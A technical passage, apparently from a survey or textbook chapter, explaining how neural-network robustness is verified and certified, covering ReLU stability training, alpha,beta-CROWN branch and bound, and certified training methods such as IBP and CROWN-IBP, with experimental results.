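Both networks have the same total number of ReLUs, but for an average image 546 are unstable in the adversarially trained network and only 121 in the other. The verifier could also rule out fewer of the nine wrong classes in advance for the adversarially trained network, about three compared with six or seven for the other.

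### When the same recipe fails

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) applied a newer version of the verifier to another MNIST network with the same convolutional architecture, also trained with PGD for ε = 0.1. Given an hour for each of the first 100 test images, the verifier proved only 19 robust. It found counterexamples or misclassifications for 4 and left the other 77 undecided. The network averaged 1,518 unstable ReLUs per image, almost three times as many as the network of Tjeng and colleagues.

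So the architecture, the radius and the use of PGD training do not determine how hard a network is to verify. Xiao and colleagues then changed the training, and each row of the table adds one change to those above it. Except in the first row, the figures are for all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Average solving time |
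|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone (100 images, one hour each) | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| with l1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| with pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| with pruning of ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| with the ReLU stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The l1 regularisation adds the absolute values of all weights to the loss, which drives many of them towards zero. Xiao and colleagues expected this to help because fewer non-zero weights make the linear programs smaller. It also reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by two thirds, because in interval arithmetic the radius of a unit's interval is |W|r, which shrinks with the absolute values of the weights.

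The next measure sets every weight below 0.001 to zero. This halves the solving time while hardly changing the number of unstable ReLUs, so sparse weights help on their own. ReLU pruning removes the nonlinearity from units that rarely switch. A unit that is active on fewer than 10% of the training images now outputs zero, and one that is inactive on fewer than 10% passes its input through unchanged.

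Adversarial training by itself favours small weights. In a linear network, a perturbation of size ε can shift an output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so this sum must be small for the network to resist the attack. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar tendency in deeper networks, but it was far too weak to make verification practical (first row of the table).

### The ReLU stability loss

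The last row of the table adds a penalty on unstable ReLUs, for which the product u·l is negative. Counting such units would give a penalty that is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not reduce it. Xiao and colleagues use a smooth substitute and add, for every ReLU,

−tanh(1 + u·l)

to the training loss, multiplied by a small weight. For a unit that is stable by a wide margin, this term is close to −1. For a very unstable one it is close to 1. With the interval [−2, 2], for example, the product is −4 and the term is 0.995.

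For an unstable ReLU, −u·l is also twice the area of its triangle, so a lower penalty means a smaller triangle. The penalty changes fastest with u·l at −1 and is almost flat at −4, so it mainly affects units that are already fairly close to stability.

The penalty uses bounds from interval arithmetic because solving the verifier's linear programs at every training step would be too slow. Interval arithmetic can make a stable unit appear unstable but never the reverse, so the penalty covers every unit that the verifier might have to split. The error grows with depth. In the third layer of the MNIST network trained without the penalty, 32 ReLUs per image were unstable according to the verifier's bounds, compared with 70 according to interval arithmetic.

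Xiao and colleagues reduced this count to 43 with a refined version that combines the weights of successive layers wherever the ReLUs between them are always active. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs receive x + 2 and −x + 2. Both are always active, so their outputs add up to 4. Plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 3 to 5 for the sum, but the refined version cancels x and obtains exactly 4. It needs more memory, so they used it only for their smaller networks.

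The next table compares networks without and with the stability loss. Both kinds have the l1 regularisation and the two pruning steps.

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy, without / with | Certified accuracy, without / with | Average solving time, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% / 98.68% | 91.58% / 94.33% | 6.4 s / 0.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% / 98.10% | 86.45% / 89.79% | 9.4 s / 1.1 s |
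| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% / 97.33% | 77.99% / 80.68% | 11.8 s / 2.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% / 61.12% | 45.53% / 45.93% | 21.8 s / 13.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% / 40.45% | 7.09% / 20.27% | 82.9 s / 22.3 s |

On MNIST, verification becomes 4 to 13 times faster, and clean accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. With a heavier penalty, verification at ε = 0.1 becomes 65 times faster, but clean accuracy falls by one point.

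On CIFAR-10 the speed-up is only 1.6 to 3.7 times, and accuracy falls much more. At 8/255, the stability loss reduces the number of unstable ReLUs per image from 666 to 54 and nearly triples certified accuracy, but clean accuracy drops by ten points and accuracy under PGD drops from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than an MNIST classifier.

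On CIFAR-10, a larger network with four convolutional layers and two hidden layers of 512 units had slightly lower certified accuracy than the smaller network at both radii, measured over the first 1,000 images. Just computing the larger network's intervals took more than five minutes per image.

Compared with the certified training methods of the time, this approach had mixed results. On MNIST at 0.3, the best network that Eric Wong and his colleagues had trained for their relaxed certifier reached a certified accuracy of 56.90%, well below the 80.68% in the table. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their network had both a higher clean accuracy (68.28%) and a higher certified accuracy (53.89%).

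The experiments also show that an exact verifier is useful even when nobody needs a certificate. On MNIST at 0.3, the network trained with the stability loss withstood a 40-step PGD attack on 92.05% of the test images. The verifier found counterexamples for many of these, lowering the upper bound on true robust accuracy to 81.70%, so the attack had overstated robustness by at least ten points.

Exact verification also benefited from training designed for it. Without the additional measures, the verifier failed on most images even with an hour for each. The second most effective measure, after l1 regularisation, adds interval bounds on the hidden units to the loss. This is already close to certified training, although it does not bound the margin. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, reports a similar effect outside image classification, in optimisation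 problems where networks stand in for complicated functions and a mixed-integer solver searches for the best input. Penalties on the width of the intervals, on unstable ReLUs and on the gap between the relaxed and the exact optimum reduced solving times by up to four orders of magnitude.

### Modern branch and bound

Exact verifiers have changed since 2018. A general mixed-integer solver solves a linear program at each step of the search. α,β-CROWN, the most successful current verifier, instead bounds most of its subproblems with CROWN's backward substitution. This consists mainly of matrix operations, which a GPU can run for many subproblems at once.

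Plain CROWN is looser than the linear program, but two sets of adjustable numbers make up for much of the difference. The first set, α, contains the slopes of the lower lines. The verifier optimises these slopes by gradient ascent and tightens the intervals of the hidden units in the same way.

The second set, β, handles the splits. When the verifier splits a ReLU with input a and considers the case a ≥ 0, CROWN can replace the ReLU by h = a, but it cannot restrict the images to those with a ≥ 0. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) solves this by minimising m − βa instead of the margin m, where β ≥ 0 is a multiplier. When a ≥ 0, m − βa is at most m, so its minimum is a valid lower bound on the margin in this case for every β ≥ 0. For the case a < 0, Beta-CROWN minimises m + βa.

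Suppose, for example, that x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1] and that the backward substitution has produced the lower bound 1 + x₁ + 0.5x₂ on the margin. Its minimum over the box is −0.5, so the proof fails. Now let the verifier examine the case in which a ReLU with the input x₁ + x₂ is active. With β = 0.5, the expression becomes

1 + x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) = 1 + 0.5x₁,

which is never below 0.5. The proof succeeds in this case without a linear program.

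Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe further parts of α,β-CROWN in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The verifier adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. For smaller networks, it still uses a mixed-integer program, with intervals from the optimised version of CROWN.

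α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, which compared thirteen tools. In second place was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List came third. The regular track had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks, among them collision avoidance, malware detection and power grids as well as image classification. A correct proof and a correct counterexample earned 10 points each, and a wrong answer cost 150.

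The ranking can be used to choose a verifier but not to predict how many images it would certify on a given network, because the people who proposed the benchmarks also selected the problems and the time limits. According to the competition report, "exact" results may not match the network's behavior on inputs very close to the decision boundary, because many verifiers assume real-number arithmetic while the network runs with rounded numbers. As of this year, a counterexample that works only within a rounding tolerance is no longer enough to reject another tool's proof.

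### Larger networks today

Modern branch and bound works well on small adversarially trained networks. In Chiu and Zhang's l-infinity test at ε = 0.1, α,β-CROWN certified nearly all the images on which the attack had failed.

CNN-7, the architecture on which researchers compare most certified training methods, is much harder to verify. De Palma ran a branch-and-bound verifier with the bounds of α,β-CROWN on four adversarially trained versions of it, for up to 600 seconds per image. The tests used CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet64. The last two are collections of small photographs with 200 and 1,000 classes. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Certified accuracy was measured on the first 500 test images.

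| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier certified only six images out of 500, even though all four networks had been trained with l1 regularisation, which had raised certified accuracy from 19% to 82% on the small MNIST network.

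TinyImageNet is the exception. The small radius cannot fully explain this, since ImageNet64 had the same radius. The choice of images may have contributed. De Palma's certified networks reached 32.6% on the first 500 images of TinyImageNet but averaged 27.6% over the full test set, so these images seem to be easier than most. On ImageNet64 they reached 5.6% on the first 500 images and 14.1% over the full test set, so there the first 500 seem to be harder. Even on these harder images, the certified networks did better than the adversarially trained network, on which the verifier certified none.

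These figures do not show that the networks lack robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AutoAttack finds no adversarial example for 73% of the images, and for nearly all of these there is neither a counterexample nor a proof. More time might settle some of them, but if 72% of a 10,000-image test set ran to the 600-second limit, one machine would already need about 50 days.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report a similar result with α,β-CROWN itself in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They adversarially trained five CNN-7 networks, two for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and one for TinyImageNet, and gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image. It proved none of the first ten images robust on any of the five networks.

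Ten images are a small sample. If the true success rate were 17.4%, as in De Palma's test on TinyImageNet, ten failures in a row would still occur about 15% of the time. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the result on MNIST at ε = 0.1, because AutoAttack fails on 98.97% of the test images. An older verifier had certified 92.79% at the same radius on the convolutional network of Tjeng and colleagues. Both results are on MNIST, so the obstacle must be the network rather than the dataset.

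### When this option is practical

Adversarial training followed by exact verification is a reasonable choice for a network of a few hundred or a few thousand ReLUs, as long as training also keeps the weights sparse. The l1 regularisation and the two pruning steps lowered the clean accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST network by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so there is little reason to leave them out.

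Exact verification is also practical for networks with few inputs, because the verifier can split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. The competition's best-known benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters.

Someone who must assess a finished network and cannot retrain it has to verify it as it is. An exact verifier may still determine whether the network is robust on a few important inputs, with hours of computation for each, or find counterexamples that an attack missed. Branch and bound is also useful after certified training, where it can prove robustness for images that the relaxed certifier alone cannot.

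Before a long run, it helps to compute the intervals for a few dozen images and count the unstable ReLUs. In the MNIST experiments at ε = 0.1, the verifier left 3% of the images undecided with 546 unstable ReLUs per image and a limit of 20 minutes. With 1,518 unstable ReLUs per image and a limit of an hour, it left 77% undecided. The count is only a rough guide, though. The larger network that Xiao and colleagues trained for ε = 0.3 had just 251 unstable ReLUs per image, but the verifier still left 24% of the images undecided with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

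## The second option: training on the certifier's own bound

The ReLU stability loss of Xiao and colleagues uses interval bounds on the hidden units but no bound on the margin. In certified training, a relaxed certifier computes a lower bound on each margin at every step, and gradient descent changes the weights to raise these bounds.

### The certified loss

Let m̲ⱼ be the certifier's lower bound on the margin mⱼ over the box B(x). The certified loss is the ordinary cross-entropy with these bounds in place of the margins:

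ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−m̲ⱼ)).

At any image x′ in the box, each margin mⱼ(x′) is at least m̲ⱼ, so each term exp(−mⱼ(x′)) is at most exp(−m̲ⱼ). The loss at x′ is therefore at most the certified loss. This holds for every x′ in the box, so the certified loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved this for every loss that meets two conditions. First, adding the same constant to all scores must leave the loss unchanged. The true class's score can then be subtracted from every score, which leaves 0 for the true class and −mⱼ for each wrong class j, so the loss depends only on the margins. Second, raising a wrong class's score must never lower the loss. Replacing −mⱼ with the larger number −m̲ⱼ therefore cannot lower it.

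Cross-entropy and the hinge loss meet both conditions, but the squared error between the scores and a fixed target vector meets neither. The zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, also meets both. Its certified version is 1 for every image without a certificate, so its average over a dataset is one minus the certified accuracy. But the zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent needs a smooth loss such as cross-entropy.

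Even with exact margin bounds, the certified loss can exceed the worst-case loss when there are several wrong classes. The certified loss adds up the worst case for each wrong class, and these may occur at different images.

The two-unit network from the first section has a single margin, so the relaxation is the only source of error. The margin's smallest value is 0.5, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.474. The triangle relaxation's bound of −0.5 gives a certified loss of 0.974, and the IBP bound of −1.5 gives 1.701.

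### Why the loss improves robustness and tightness together

Any certified bound equals the smallest true margin minus a gap that comes from the relaxation. Gradient descent can raise the bound by increasing the true margin, which makes the network more robust, or by reducing the gap, which makes the certifier tighter. Either change lowers the certified loss, even without a separate penalty on the gap.

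A single gradient step on the two-unit network illustrates this. Write its margin as

m = b − ReLU(x₁ + t·x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − t·x₂),

with b = 2.5 and t = 1 at the start, and let training change only b and t. The table compares a step of size 0.5 on three losses. For the worst-case loss, it assumes an attack that finds the worst input, (1, 0).

| Loss | b | t | Smallest margin | Triangle bound | IBP bound |
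|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Worst-case loss | 2.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| Certified loss, triangle | 2.81 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.12 | −0.57 |
| Certified loss, IBP | 2.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

All three steps raise b, which raises the true margin, but only the steps on the certified losses reduce t. After the step on the triangle relaxation's loss, the triangle relaxation can prove robustness but IBP still cannot. After the step on the IBP loss, both can. The IBP step is the largest because the cross-entropy is steeper where the bound is lower, and because t has twice the weight in the IBP bound.

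Reducing t doesn't reduce accuracy here, since x₂ isn't needed for classification. In a real network, the weights that widen the gap may also help to distinguish the classes, in which case certified training tightens the bound but lowers accuracy somewhat.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, give another reason to prefer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The lower bound that adversarial training minimises is misleadingly small at weights where the attack is weak, so the optimiser may drift towards them. Minimising an upper bound instead tends to move the optimiser away from weights where the bound is loose, because the bound is too large there.

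### A semidefinite bound for one hidden layer

Raghunathan and colleagues designed one of the first trainable certificates, for networks with a single hidden layer. It is the gradient certificate from the cross-tests described earlier. If no pixel moves by more than ε, the margin can fall by at most ε times the largest l1 norm (sum of absolute values) that its gradient reaches in the box. With one hidden layer, unit i contributes vᵢWᵢ to this gradient when it is active and nothing when it is inactive, where Wᵢ contains its incoming weights and vᵢ is its weight in the margin. Hence

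m(x′) ≥ m(x) − ε · max over s of ‖Σᵢ sᵢvᵢWᵢ‖₁, with every sᵢ between 0 and 1.

The maximum is taken over every combination of active and inactive units, including those that no image in the box produces. It therefore depends only on the weights, so one calculation for each pair of classes covers all images.

Finding this maximum is still a hard problem, similar to MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Raghunathan and colleagues replace it with a semidefinite relaxation. On the two-unit network, the exact maximum is 2, which would give the correct lower bound of 0.5. The relaxation's maximum is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which lowers the bound to 0.09. The later semidefinite certificate for deeper networks gives the same value on this network.

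Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would be too slow, so they use the dual problem. For each pair of classes they add the penalty

D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σₖ max(cₖ, 0)

to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a small weight. M is a matrix built from the network's weights, D is its number of rows, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all are negative. The vector c contains dual variables, which training adjusts along with the weights. Every choice of c gives a valid bound, so a certificate is available at any point in training without solving the semidefinite program.

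Unlike the general recipe, this design adds the bound to the ordinary loss as a penalty instead of replacing the margins with it. The ordinary loss raises the margin at the unperturbed image, and the penalty limits how far a perturbation can lower it.

The extra computation comes from finding eigenvalues. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but each training step uses only the nine that involve one randomly chosen class. For an MNIST network with 500 hidden units, a step requires computing the top eigenvectors of nine matrices with 1,285 rows each. The amount of this computation does not grow with the number of images in the batch. Certifying networks trained in other ways requires solving the full semidefinite programs, which took about eight hours per network.

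The first results, from January 2018, are now mainly of historical interest. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the network reached a clean accuracy of 95.8% and a certified accuracy of 65%. Its error under a PGD attack was 16%, compared with 11% for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks with the usual penalties on the size of the weight matrices. Under attack, those networks had error rates above 35%, the certified limit on the first network's error under any attack.

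Training on this penalty fits the network to the gradient certificate, so other certifiers may not be able to prove its robustness. In the cross-tests, the linear program could prove almost nothing about such a network, although the later semidefinite certificate did well on it. A more serious limitation was that the method only worked for networks with one hidden layer.

### The dual linear program

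Wong and Kolter's method applies to deeper networks, including convolutional ones. It starts from the linear program of the triangle relaxation, which is far too slow to solve during training. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison in which linear programming took 34 to 1,523 times as long as a closed-form bound. Training would also have to differentiate through the solver, which takes even more computation.

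Wong and Kolter avoid the solver because any admissible solution of the dual problem gives a valid lower bound on the margin. They choose one by a fixed rule. In terms of the ReLU, this amounts to using two parallel lines, both with the slope of the triangle's top side:

λa ≤ h ≤ λ(a − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

Zhu and colleagues offer a helpful way to read this. An unstable ReLU becomes a linear unit h = λa + p, where an adversary may choose p anywhere between 0 and λ|l|. The relaxed network is therefore linear, but the adversary can perturb its hidden units as well as its input. Its worst-case margin is

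m̲ = c·x + d − ε‖c‖₁ − Σₖ λₖ|lₖ| · max(0, −gₖ).

The first two terms are the linear network's margin at the unperturbed image. The third is the effect of the input perturbation. The last term sums over the unstable units, and gₖ is the coefficient of unit k's output in the margin. The adversary adds p only where this coefficient is negative.

One backward pass computes all the coefficients. It starts with 1 for the true class and −1 for the wrong one, then multiplies by the transposed weights at each linear layer. At each ReLU it multiplies by 0 if the unit is always inactive, by 1 if it is always active, and by λ if it is unstable. Apart from the factor λ, this is how backpropagation computes a gradient. Wong and Kolter call the pass a dual network.

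On the two-unit network, λ is 0.5 for both units. The linear part of the margin is 2.5 − x₁, which the input perturbation can reduce to 1.5. Each hidden unit can then lower the margin by another 1, so the bound is −0.5 and the certified loss is 0.974, the same as with the full linear program.

The same computation supplies the intervals l and u, layer by layer, and this is the slow part. The l1 norms require every coefficient explicitly, which takes a separate pass through the network for each pixel and each unstable unit. Training a small convolutional network on MNIST took about five hours for 100 passes through the training data on one GPU. Wong and Kolter estimate that this is two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

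Their first results, from 2017, included the following accuracies. HAR is a dataset for recognising human activities from smartphone sensors.

| Dataset and radius | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, certified training | Under PGD, certified training | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.93% | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | 90.64% | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| HAR, 0.05 | 95.05% | 92.20% | 78.48% | 78.10% |

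The same bound certified no images on the ordinarily trained MNIST and FashionMNIST networks. After certified training, certified accuracy is close to accuracy under attack, so the relaxation can be only slightly loose. The weights partly explain this. Few ReLUs in the trained MNIST network are unstable, and about 90% of the units in the last hidden layer are inactive over the whole box. Many filters contain only a few non-zero weights, and some contain none.

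Wong and Kolter's bound lies below the linear program's, so the full linear program and an exact verifier can also certify every image it certifies. In Salman and colleagues' tests, optimising the linear program on a network trained with this bound added only about one percentage point to the share of images certified. However, the gradient certificate fails on such a network, and IBP may fail too, as in the two-unit example.

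Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on the gap. They take the worst input of the relaxed network, run the real network on it, and compare the two margins. On the two-unit network the margins are −0.5 and 0.5, a difference of 1. A more effective variant compares the inputs of the hidden ReLUs instead of the final margins. Both variants raised certified accuracy in all their experiments. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a relaxation can be exact even when some units are unstable, so training doesn't always need to stabilise every ReLU.

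### Random projections

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, removed the need for a separate pass per pixel by estimating the l1 norms with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. If r is a vector of independent Cauchy numbers, the median of |c·r| is exactly ‖c‖₁. For c = (3, −4), |c·r| is equally likely to be above or below 7.

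The method estimates the products c·r without computing the individual entries of c. It sends a few random vectors through the linear dual network and takes the median of the absolute results. The same approach works for the sums over unstable units, because max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2. With a fixed number of random vectors, the computation grows in proportion to the size of the network instead of its square, so it is a constant multiple of the computation for ordinary training.

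Wong and colleagues use the projections only in training, because they give an estimate of the bound, which can't prove robustness. For the test images, they compute the exact bound, which takes less memory than it would in training because there are no gradients to store. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, training with 50 random vectors gave a certified accuracy of 95.01%, compared with 95.52% for training on the exact bound. With ten vectors, one pass through the training data took less than a minute.

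The same work extended the method to residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. The projections made it possible to train one with 107,496 hidden units on CIFAR-10, at 28 minutes per pass. At 2/255, this training produced the 53.89% certified accuracy that Xiao and colleagues used for comparison. At 8/255, the residual network reached 28.67% clean and 21.78% certified accuracy. At the same radius, a convolutional network with 62,464 units had lower clean accuracy than one with 6,244 units (19.44% against 27.76%) and lower certified accuracy (16.57% against 20.75%).

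Wong and colleagues attribute such results to excessive regularisation. The term ε‖c‖₁ in the bound penalises large products of weights, and the penalty grows with the radius. In their networks it drove many filters to zero, leaving much of the capacity unused.

Their remedy was a cascade, in which each network trains only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At 2/255 it raised certified accuracy to 63.59% but lowered clean accuracy from 68.28% to 64.07%.

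### Training on interval bounds

Wong and Kolter also examined interval arithmetic and concluded that its bounds were far too loose to be of much use for robust classification. In a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units, one output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85 over the box. Their own bound was close to this range, while interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47.

Those intervals came from an untrained network. Less than a year later, Gowal and colleagues showed that training could adapt a network until interval bounds were tight on it. Their training loss combines the certified loss, computed from the IBP bounds on the margins, with the ordinary loss at the unperturbed image:

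κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss).

They lower κ from 1 to 0.5 during training while raising the radius from zero, a schedule they needed for stability. Because the ordinary loss is usually smaller, the mixture is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. On the two-unit network with t = 0, where IBP is exact, the worst-case loss is 0.47 but the mixture with κ = 0.5 is 0.28. The certificates remain valid because they depend on the margin bounds, not the training loss.

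IBP takes little compute, and the amount does not depend on the number of pixels or unstable units. This made it possible to train larger networks and try many more settings. The largest network in the main experiments had 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters.

Matthew Mirman and colleagues had already trained with intervals, or boxes, in DiffAI. They also trained on other geometric shapes, including zonotopes, which preserve some of the dependence between units. Jovanović and colleagues describe a hybrid of boxes and zonotopes, hBox, which keeps the exact linear relation for stable units and replaces the output of each unstable unit with an interval from 0 to u. On the two-unit network, where both units are unstable, this again gives −1.5. Gowal and colleagues used a different loss from DiffAI, merged the last layer into the margin and added the training schedule. Their results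 contradicted the view that good certified accuracy required tighter shapes than boxes.

The first results, from 2018, raised the best certified accuracy on MNIST, excluding cascades, from 96.33% to 97.77% at ε = 0.1, and from 80.68% (Xiao and colleagues) to 91.95% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they raised it from 21.78% to 32.04%. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, which reached a certified accuracy of 6.13% at ε = 1/255. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

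The bound may not account for the whole improvement, because its fast computation also allowed larger networks and more tuning. The certified accuracies for MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from an exact verifier with a limit of ten minutes per image, so IBP alone may certify somewhat lower accuracies.

IBP is the loosest of these relaxations, so a network trained on its bound can be checked with many other certifiers. The triangle's linear program never gives a worse bound than IBP if it starts from intervals at least as tight, so it also succeeds wherever IBP does. An exact verifier can use the IBP bounds to rule out most of the search. CROWN, however, can fail on an image that IBP certifies. Suppose a ReLU has an input a between −1 and 2, and its output h enters the margin with a positive coefficient. IBP bounds h below by 0, but CROWN uses the line h = a as its lower bound, which goes down to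 −1.

### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues combined the IBP and CROWN bounds in CROWN-IBP. A forward pass with IBP computes the intervals for the hidden units, and a single backward pass with CROWN then bounds the margins. This certifier appeared earlier as CROWN with IBP intervals.

As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, training moves gradually from the CROWN-IBP bound to the plain IBP bound. The bound at any point is

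m̲ = β · m̲(CROWN-IBP) + (1 − β) · m̲(IBP),

with β going from 1 to 0 as the radius grows. A weighted average of two lower bounds is itself a lower bound, so the loss stays valid throughout. On the two-unit network, the certified loss is 0.974 at β = 1, 1.313 at β = 0.5 and 1.701 at β = 0.

CROWN-IBP takes more computation than IBP but less than CROWN. CROWN runs a backward computation for every hidden layer, with one row of coefficients for each unit. CROWN-IBP runs only the final one, with one row for each wrong class. That means nine rows on CIFAR-10, but 199 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 999 on ImageNet64, so the backward pass again takes a lot of computation.

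Xu and colleagues introduced loss fusion in the same year, which removes this dependence on the number of classes. It treats the loss as the last layer of the network and bounds it directly instead of bounding each margin separately. The cross-entropy contains the sum Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ). The exponential is convex, so between any two points on its curve it lies below the line that joins them. IBP provides a range for each margin, and replacing each exponential with its line over this range turns the sum into one linear expression in the scores. A backward pass with a single row then gives an upper bound on the sum and therefore on the loss.

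The saving requires an extra relaxation, which can raise the certified loss. On the two-unit network, the line over the range from −2.5 to 1.5 raises it from 0.974 to 1.48, and nothing is saved because there is only one wrong class. With several wrong classes, fusion also has an advantage, because it uses a single input that is bad for the whole sum, whereas separate margin bounds may each use a different one.

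The final value of β determines which certifier suits the finished network. If β falls to 0, the last part of training uses only IBP bounds, and the network suits the same certifiers as one trained with IBP from the start. If β stays at 1, the hidden intervals still come from IBP, but certification may require CROWN's backward pass for the final bound. Jovanović and colleagues kept β at 1 when training an MNIST network for ε = 0.3 and reached a certified accuracy of 75.4%, compared with 86.8% for plain IBP, even though CROWN-IBP is usually tighter on a given network.

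## Choosing the bound: why a looser one often trains better

Training with the loosest bound often produces the best network, even though a tighter relaxation usually certifies more images on a fixed network. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five relaxations and certified each result at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. Tightness in the table is 100 times the average radius that the relaxation certifies on a network with ordinary training.

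| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

DeepZ is the relaxation with two parallel lines that Wong and Kolter used, and hBox is the hybrid of boxes and zonotopes. CROWN-IBP here means training on the CROWN-IBP bound without the usual switch to IBP. Jovanović and colleagues call the pattern the paradox of certified training.

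### Why the optimiser is the main suspect

With a perfect optimiser, training with a strictly tighter relaxation would certify at least as many images as training with a looser one. If relaxation A certifies every image that relaxation B certifies, whatever the weights, then A certifies at least as many images as B at the weights that are best for B. A certifies no fewer at the weights that are best for A.

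Jovanović and colleagues prove this, but only a few pairs of relaxations, including hBox and IBP, meet their theorem's condition. On the network trained with IBP, hBox also certifies 86.8% of the images, so training with hBox failed to find weights that would have raised its certified accuracy by three percentage points. The theorem doesn't apply to CROWN, which can fail on images that IBP certifies. The theorem also concerns certified accuracy on one set of images, whereas training minimises a cross-entropy on another set, so part of the gap could have other causes.

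The choice of certifier does not explain IBP's advantage. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a small three-layer network and checked every trained network with the same exact verifier. IBP training again gave the highest certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at both small and large radii. An attack succeeded on nearly all the images that the verifier could not certify, so the networks trained with tighter bounds were less robust, not just harder to certify.

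### How far the pattern extends

Jovanović and colleagues compared the five relaxations at large radii on six combinations of dataset and network, and IBP did best on five. Some of the differences could be due to chance. On a fully connected MNIST network, IBP reached 74.0% and CROWN-IBP 70.5%, but over ten random seeds IBP ranged from 65.0% to 74.0% and averaged 70.7%. Doubling the learning rate lowered IBP to 61.1% on this network, while CROWN-IBP stayed at 70.3%. The evidence from the convolutional network is firmer, since the worst of ten IBP runs still reached 85.0%.

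The radius matters a great deal. These are certified accuracies on MNIST after training with three of the relaxations:

| Network | ε | IBP | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 89.5% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| Fully connected | 0.2 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 80.6% |
| Fully connected | 0.3 | 74.0% | 64.2% | 57.3% |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 94.6% | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 91.3% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
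| Convolutional | 0.3 | 86.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

At a radius of 0.1, the tighter bounds do as well as IBP or better, but at 0.3 they do 10 to 17 points worse. An explanation of the paradox should therefore also explain why it grows with the radius.

### Jumps in the loss

The first property that Jovanović and colleagues blame is discontinuity: a tiny change in the weights can change the bound abruptly. Their example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one trainable number w, and the output

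ReLU(x + w) + 1.

For w between −1 and 1, the ReLU is unstable and the smallest output is 1. CROWN's lower line depends on whether the unit's input range extends further below zero or above it. If w is negative, the line is h = 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1, which is exact. If w is positive, the line is h = x + w, which falls to w − 1, so the bound is only w. As w rises through zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0 while the true minimum stays at 1.

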